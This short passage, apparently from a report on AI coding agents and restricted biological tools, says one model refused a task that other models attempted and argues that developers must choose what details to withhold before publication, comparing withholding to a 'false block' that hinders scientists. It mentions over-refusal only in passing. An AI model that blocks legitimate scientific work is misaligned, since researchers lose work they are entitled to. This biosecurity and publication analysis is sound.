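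Claude Fable 5 refused the task, while other closed and open-weight models attempted it. Developers who want to restrict a biological tool can't rely on every coding agent to refuse, so they have to decide before publication which details and data to withhold. Like a false block, withholding them hinders other scientists, who need those details to check the work and build on it.
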